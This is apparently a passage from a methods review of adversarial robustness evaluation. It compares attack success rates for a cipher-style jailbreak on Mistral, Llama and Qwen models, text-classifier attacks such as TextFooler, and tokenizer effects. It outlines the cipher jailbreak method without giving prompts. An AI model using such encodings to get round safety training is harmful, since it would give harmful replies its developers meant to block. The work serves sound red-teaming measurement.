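An attack can fail because its settings don't suit the model. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches a model a code and then sends the request in that code. They used 100 harmful requests and generated one reply per request and setting. Their results allow four different comparisons of the same two models:

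| Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with the best setting for Mistral | 81% | 1% | 80 points |
| ASR with the best setting for each model | 81% | 17% | 64 points |
| Average ASR over all 36 settings | 16% | 3% | 13 points |
| Requests that succeed with at least one setting | 100% | 43% | 57 points |

Mistral is easier to attack than Llama in every row, but the gap in success rate ranges from 13 to 80 points. A researcher who tuned the attack on Mistral and reused it on Llama would overstate the difference.

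The attack settings even affect whether attacks succeed more often against Qwen3 0.6B or Llama 3.1 8B. The setting that worked best against Mistral succeeded on 37% of requests against Qwen3 and 1% against Llama. When the code changed only 8 of the 26 letters, 12% of requests succeeded against Qwen3 under at least one setting and 16% did against Llama, but this gap is small enough to be chance. A low rate may also mean that a model couldn't read the code, which would be a lack of ability rather than robustness.

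*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) describes a similar problem with 18 image classifiers. One attack requires the wrong label's score to exceed the others by a chosen margin. The range of scores varies between networks, so the same margin is harder to reach on some of them for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The remedy is to tune the attack separately for each model with the same search budget. In the experiment by Maple and colleagues, this took 3,600 replies per model, and a study of training data would have to repeat the tuning for every fine-tuned version. The experimenter should tune on one set of requests and measure success on another, because choosing the best of 36 results on the same requests favours results that were high by chance.

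Maple and colleagues recommend reporting both the average success rate over settings and the share of requests that succeed with at least one setting. The second measure is useful to a defender, but trying all 36 settings also means trying each request 36 times. Without a test that repeats one setting 36 times, the effect of varying the settings can't be separated from the effect of making more attempts.

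### Text length and meaning

*TCAB* fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six datasets and ran twelve attacks on each classifier. Averaged over the attacks, the success rate ranges from 44% on long IMDB film reviews to 79% on comments from news sites. Across the three models, it ranges only from 61% to 66%. The range across datasets is seven times as wide as the range across models, so the dataset appears at first to matter much more.

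This may be partly because each attack could send at most 500 queries to the classifier, however long the text was. Jin and colleagues found that the number of queries TextFooler needs grows almost in proportion to text length, at two to eight queries per word. *TextDecepter* (2020) gives an average length of 215 words for IMDB reviews. A review of that length would need at least 430 queries, so many longer reviews would have reached the limit. An attack that runs out of queries usually counts as a failure, as it does in *CERT-ED* (2024), which makes the classifier look robust.

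TextFooler succeeded on 51% of the IMDB reviews but on 94% of the short film-review extracts in the SST-2 dataset. VIPER, which replaces letters with similar-looking ones, succeeded more often on IMDB (88%) than on SST-2 (63%). Longer texts can help an attacker by offering more places to edit. If the limit is 10% of the words, an attacker can change 21 words in a 215-word review but only two in a 20-word extract. But *TextBugger* (2018) reports that length had little effect on the success rate against three commercial services for texts of up to 200 words.

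Experimenters can control for text length by raising the query limit in proportion to it or by comparing only texts of similar length. At eight queries per word, the limit for an 885-word article, the average length in one fake-news collection, would be about 7,000 queries. Matching texts by length takes less computation but discards data, and two corpora may have few texts of similar length.

Some successful edits also change a text's true label. When people rated a sample of successful attacks from *TCAB*, the original label still fitted 51% of the altered texts from SST-2 and 81% of those from Wikipedia discussion pages. The attacks' average success rates were 61% on SST-2 and 51% on Wikipedia. Multiplying these rates by the shares that kept their label gives about 31% and 41%, which reverses the order of the two datasets. This correction is rough, because the raters may have disagreed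 with some labels even before the texts were altered.

Stricter automatic limits reduce the problem but can change the ASR greatly. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), tighter rules on meaning and grammar cut TextFooler's success rate against BERT on film reviews from 91.1% to 10.6%. Human checks are more reliable but take a lot of work. For *TCAB*, five people rated each of 5,581 altered texts, which made nearly 28,000 ratings.

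### Tokenizers

Pretrained models often split the same text into different tokens, so a typo may turn a familiar word into several unfamiliar fragments for one model and barely affect another. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) measured this by pretraining 14 models with the same architecture, mix of training texts and starting values but different tokenizers. They then asked the models simple questions, both in their original form and with typos, missing accents, decorative letters and other changes that were not chosen to fool the models.

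On average, the models lost between 17% and 27% of their original accuracy. Three models that shared a tokenizer but had 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters lost between 22% and 26%. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that the tokenizer matters more than model size. That conclusion depends heavily on one unusual tokenizer, TokenMonster. Without it, losses range from 22% to 27% across tokenizers, about the same as across model sizes.

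The tokenizer can make a much larger difference for some kinds of edit. Decorative letters reduced accuracy by 51% to 61% in 13 of the models but by only 11% in the remaining one, whose tokenizer first converts them to ordinary letters. An attack using such letters would make that model look far more robust than the others, even though its layers and training texts were unremarkable.

Fine-tuning data can also change a model's sensitivity to tokenization. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split the same texts into valid but unusual tokens. Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.7% of its performance on average, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3 8B and 9.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning on examples split in several ways made the models less sensitive, and doing this only in English also helped in other languages.

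When a study limits an attack to a fixed number of tokens, the tokenizer also affects how much text the attacker can add. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, 100 billion tokens correspond to about 100 gigabytes of text with a tokenizer that splits text into single bytes, and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's tokenizer. At the same rates, an attacker who may add 20 tokens gets about 20 bytes of ordinary text with the byte tokenizer and 94 with Gemma 2's. Setting the limit in characters avoids this difference and takes little extra work, although attacks that search over tokens must be adapted somewhat.

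Pretraining the models with the same tokenizer fully solves the problem, but it is expensive. Models with different tokenizers see different amounts of text when trained on the same number of tokens, so a study comparing tokenizers must choose which amount to keep equal. Altıntaş and colleagues kept the number of tokens equal, then retrained four models on equal amounts of text and found that the amount of text didn't explain the differences in robustness. A study that changes only the fine-tuning data avoids the problem, since every version of the model keeps the same tokenizer.
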